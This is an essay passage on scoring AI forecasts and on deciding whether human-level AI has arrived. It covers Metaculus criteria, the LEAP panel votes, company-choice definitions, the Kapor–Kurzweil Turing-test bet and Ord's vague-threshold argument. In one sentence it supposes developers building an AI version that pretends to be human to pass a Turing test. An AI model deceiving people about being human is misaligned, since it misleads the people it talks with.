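The largest miss was on when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem. AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 gave a median of about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, on 8 September 2026, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts.

The median doesn't show what probability the researchers gave to such an early date. Someone who assumed the same chance every year, adding up to 50% by 2054, would have given a probability of only about 4% by September 2026. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027.

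Other groups expected the result sooner than the researchers did, but still not in 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In June 2026, the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a prediction website, had a median forecast of December 2035. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so that date includes some time for publication.

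AI has had other successes in mathematics besides the Navier–Stokes solution. In May 2026 it disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the proof without hesitation if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, of which 103 remained open and 93 were partly solved. Mathematicians are more likely to write papers about attempts that worked, so these counts don't give AI's success rate.

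A fixed list of problems gives a better idea of AI's success rate. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 AI had solved ten of the 49 open problems in a FrontierMath collection, five alone and five with human help. That is 20%, compared with 94% on FrontierMath questions whose answers are already known. The gap shows how much a score can depend on the kind of mathematics tested. The 20% doesn't mean that AI is worse than mathematicians, since no human had solved any of the 49 problems when the collection was compiled.

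### From the grades to an arrival date

These misses weaken late forecasts for human-level AI most when those forecasts relied on slow progress in mathematics and programming. An expert who put AGI in 2060 because they expected AI to need until 2054 to solve a famous problem has lost that reason. The misses do much less to weaken a 2060 forecast made because robotics and long, disorderly projects seem hard.

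The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether AI's gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming. It adds that benchmark tasks leave out features of real software work such as limited resources, incomplete information and coordination with others. Benchmark scores could therefore keep exceeding forecasts while general ability improves more slowly.

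Revenue is evidence against the simplest version of this argument, because customers pay for work they find useful, and the forecasters underestimated revenue by more than they underestimated most benchmarks. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. But the reviewer at Second Thoughts argues that revenue is still low for systems as capable as the benchmarks imply. Revenue also depends on prices and how quickly businesses adopt AI, so it can't show by itself when human-level AI will arrive.

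The choice of questions makes the record look more relevant than it is. The AI Digest's organisers chose questions that track the worldview behind *AI 2027*, and about half concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Benchmarks produce a clear number within a year, but that also makes them easy for companies to optimise for. There is no equally clear yearly score for the judgement needed to run a long project, which is one of the things forecasters disagree about most.

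The reviewer also argued that people who expect an explosion in AI's abilities and people who expect slower change make the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that this would make all earlier evidence useless, and the reviewer softened the claim to "do not diverge much". Lifland expects useful evidence before strong AGI arrives, but thinks people will need to interpret it carefully and run experiments to get better evidence.

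The most informative predictions would be those on which forecasters with different timelines disagree, such as how much AI will speed up research next year or whether it can design a useful experiment. The forecasters would need to record their probabilities in advance and explain why each result should change their date. LEAP already collects reasons, so it could compare panelists who expect a late date for different reasons instead of grouping them by date.

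The next questions from the 2022 tournament can be graded in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

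## Deciding whether human-level AI has arrived

Nobody can score a forecast of when AGI will arrive until someone can tell whether it exists, which is hard to do. Forecasters therefore need a resolution criterion, a rule that decides whether the event has happened. They have tried lists of tests, a panel vote, a hypothetical choice faced by a company, and a bet with detailed rules.

### A list of tests

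Metaculus has run two questions about AGI since 2020. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system to meet four conditions. It must pass a text-only Turing test like the one used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. It must score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics exam, and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

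The harder question is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). The system has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari and pass a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test" in which the judges can send images and audio as well as text. It also has to average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, copied these criteria for its own version of the question.

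Both Metaculus questions were still open in mid-2026. The median forecast for the easier one was then June 2028, with a 25% chance by November 2026 and a 75% chance by March 2032. About a year earlier, the median had been February 2027, so it had moved 16 months later while AI was advancing faster than most other forecasts had predicted. The median for the harder question moved earlier, from October 2033 in October 2025 to February 2033 in mid-2026. By late 2026 it was 15 April 2030.

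The forecast date for the easier definition may be slipping because nobody is trying to meet its conditions. Somebody has to build one system that passes all four tests, run the tests and announce the result. AI companies have little commercial reason to train a model on an old video game, or to limit the SAT material in its training data to "less than ten SAT exams", as the rules require.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met by February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. But Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single system to meet the conditions, so the count under its rules could still be zero.

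A criterion can also depend on an institution that disappears. Five forecasters answered Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), giving a median of July 2031. The question closed as "Ambiguous" in March 2025, presumably because the contest was no longer running.

Even a system that met every condition on the harder list might not be human-level. Apart from the two-hour conversation and the model car, the tasks are short, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to run a project for a month. A company could also train one network specifically on the listed tasks.

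Conversely, an AI that could do every office job might still fail because it can't control a robot hand. It might also fail the Turing test by refusing to explain how to make a chemical weapon, because the judges would recognize it as an AI from the refusal. Its developers could avoid this by building a version that pretends to be human.

Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that eventually meets the harder list won't deserve to be called AGI. The market's creator will resolve it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI, which is the kind of personal judgement the list was meant to replace.

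### A panel vote

The Forecasting Research Institute openly relies on judgement. It asks LEAP panelists how likely it is that most of them will come to agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work. AI is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, which is sensible because otherwise AI tools that improved people's work would also make the standard for AGI harder to meet.

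A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system better than nine professionals in ten but worse than the best would meet only the main text's definition, so two panelists could agree about everything the system can do and still vote differently.

Panelists who vote can consider things nobody thought to put on a list. A vote also gives a definite date, when the share who say yes passes 50%, even if AI improves gradually. But forecasters then have to predict the panelists' opinions as well as the technology. LEAP's surveys are due to run until 2028, while the experts' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2050, so someone would have to assemble another panel, or forecasters would have to guess how one would have voted.

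The institute at first treated a forecast of the panel's opinions as a forecast of AI progress. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

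A reader objected that even a correct probability would only be the chance that the rapid scenario came *closest* of the three, not the chance that everything in it happens. The institute agreed to fix this. The reader then noticed a more serious problem, that the answers were predicted vote shares, not probabilities. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, reached the same conclusion, discussed it with the institute and published a detailed explanation. In November 2025 the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

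An invented example shows why nobody can recover the probability from the vote share. Suppose 80% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and 10% would choose it even if it weren't. If $p$ is the chance of rapid progress, the expected vote share is

$$0.8p+0.1(1-p),$$

which equals 23% when $p$ is about 19%. That is close to the reported figure. But an expert who is certain that progress won't be rapid, and that 23% of the panel will wrongly say it was, would give the same answer. The later AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority.

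### A choice no company has to make

Under the AI Futures Project's definition, an Automated Coder exists when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues similarly define a Superhuman AI Researcher as existing roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

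This approach is attractive because it compares how useful people and AI are in real work, including the parts that no benchmark covers. But nobody will observe a company choosing between its engineers and its AI, because it can keep both. Managers could say which they would keep, though they might tailor their answers to investors or regulators. Their answers would also depend on how disruptive it would be to switch. A company that had reorganised all its work around AI might prefer to lose its engineers, even if engineers would be more useful than AI to a company that had never used AI.

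Readers have also asked who counts as a coder and whether the people in the comparison may use any AI. One asked how likely it was that AI had already reached the milestone. If people who follow the forecast closely can't tell whether the milestone has been reached, outsiders will have trouble grading the forecast.

Companies publish some relevant measurements. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic index in which Claude led 26% of the measured work on developing models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But researchers still set the tasks and supervised, and the index can't show how the work would have gone without them.

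An experiment would come closer to showing whether human-level AI has arrived. One prediction in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from Benaich's annual State of AI Report, is that an autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power. A company could run this contest, though it would first have to decide what counts as winning. If the human-led team could use AI, the contest would also be a harder test than the AI Futures Project's.

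### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, with the winnings going to charity. They agreed on detailed rules and on a committee to run the test.

Three judges each spend two hours chatting online with each of four candidates, one machine and three people. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. If no machine has met both conditions by the end of 2029, Kapor wins the bet.

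GPT-4.5's success against Jones and Bergen's interrogators doesn't settle Kurzweil's bet, because their games lasted only five or fifteen minutes. He loses if nobody holds the bet's test in time, even if a machine could have passed it.

With only three judges, luck matters too. A machine with an independent 30% chance of fooling each judge has about a 22% chance of fooling at least two. Over five trials, its chance of doing so at least once would be about 70%, though it would still have to meet the ranking requirement. The bet is still the easiest of these forecasts to settle, mainly because the two people who disagreed chose the rules together. But it settles only their disagreement about the Turing test, so someone who doubts that passing requires human-level intelligence can accept the result without changing their mind about AGI.

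### "AGI 2027"

The last of the nine predictions in the State of AI Report reads in full "AGI 2027." Neither the list nor Benaich's overview of the report defines AGI or gives a probability. In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) found that the accompanying explanation added only that AI was advancing very fast.

The omission is surprising because Benaich grades the predictions every year. Of the 69 graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. One of the misses was a prediction that AI agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales and that advertising spending on agents would reach $5 billion. People started shopping through agents, but Benaich found no evidence that sales or advertising spending had reached those levels. Lee considers this the most useful of the previous year's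 predictions because its thresholds meant it could be clearly wrong.

The report has also made vague predictions before. In 2018 it predicted that deep learning would keep dominating the discussion without major alternatives. This was graded "partial", with the comment "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this."

Lee also gives the case for leaving AGI undefined. The prediction may be more of a declaration than a measurement, and since nobody agrees on a definition, choosing one largely decides the date. AGI is decades away under a strict definition and already here under a loose one. But this disagreement is a reason to give several definitions with a probability for each, because if the definition is left blank, whoever grades the forecast can choose one after seeing the result.

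### Inside the cloud

Toby Ord defends vague terms by comparing AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers who see the cloud from below can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside it, even though they won't know which step took them into it. Ord admits that the concept becomes much less useful as AI approaches the threshold. He prefers to forecast when AI will cause civilisation-scale changes, such as making half of all people permanently unemployable or doubling the rate of technological progress.

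A commenter replied that Ord's milestones could happen at very different times and that each has the same problem. People could disagree for years about whether AI was capable of taking over from humanity, or whether someone was permanently unemployable or just unemployed. So these milestones would also become less useful as the world approached them.

Ord agreed that they were vague but knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know the deadline for solving certain problems, such as making AI safe. A forecast of when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs is easier to check, but someone would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline. The date could also depend on the last 1% of jobs, which people might keep for reasons of legal responsibility rather than because AI can't do them.

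I think Ord is right about planning, because someone deciding whether to start a ten-year project can work with a rough idea of AGI. But I think the commenter is right about scoring, since grading a forecast requires knowing whether AGI has arrived, and in 2026 people disagreed about that.

In February 2026 a group of academics argued in *Nature* that current AI already qualifies as AGI. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth across many kinds of thinking, but not perfection or the ability to do everything, since no individual person has those. Ord would set the bar a little higher but considers the question debatable.

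Legg's test for minimal AGI is stricter, because a system fails if there is even one ordinary cognitive task it can't do. Dwarkesh Patel requires AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar role, and has given 2032 as a median date. Writing for the AI Futures Project in December 2025, Kokotajlo named learning on the job and the large amount of data AI needs as the two most plausible remaining limitations. Benaich predicts that within a year an agent will fail half as often at unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, with the underlying model unchanged. If that is still a prediction, Patel's condition was probably not met in October 2026.

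Both sides can accept every test result and still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. An AI that solves famous mathematical problems but can't learn the routines of a new office could meet the *Nature* criteria but not Legg's or Patel's. Under the *Nature* criteria, AGI had already arrived months before Benaich published the forecast "AGI 2027".

Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival. He may turn out to be right, but their denials don't help show whether it has arrived, because sceptics would also deny it if it hadn't. In 2026, Legg and others who had expected AGI early were among those saying it had not yet arrived.

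### One forecast, several grades

The definition of human-level AI can strongly affect how Legg's 2011 questionnaire answers compare with the invented rival forecast, which has a median of 2080. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the evidence favours the rival by 1.75 to 1. If the *Nature* criteria are correct and AI met them in 2025 or 2026, the evidence favours Legg by about 12 to 1, the same ratio as for arrival in 2027. Changing the definition therefore changes the ratio about twentyfold, while sixteen years of waiting changed it less than twofold.

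The table gives the continuous ranked probability score of Legg's answers for three possible arrival dates, where a lower score is better. The scores show when the definition matters less. The calculation uses straight lines between his percentiles and stops at 2050.

| Definition | Assumed arrival | Legg's score, in years |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* criteria | start of 2026 | 3.5 |
| Legg's minimal AGI, at his even-odds date | end of 2028 | 3.3 |
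| LEAP's definition, at the experts' median date | 2050 | 12.1 |

Legg's distribution was wide, so moving the arrival by three years hardly affects the score. This supports Ord, because uncertainty of a few years about the arrival date does little harm to a broad forecast once human-level AI has clearly arrived. But if the strict definition takes another 24 years to satisfy, as the LEAP date implies, the score more than triples.

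A forecast should fairly be graded by the definition the forecaster had in mind, but Legg's 2009 post didn't state one, so people can still disagree about which row applies to his early forecasts. His current forecast is easier to grade because he has described his test. Someone would still have to assemble the test's thousands of tasks, and an AI company would have to give the testers full access to its system for a month or more.
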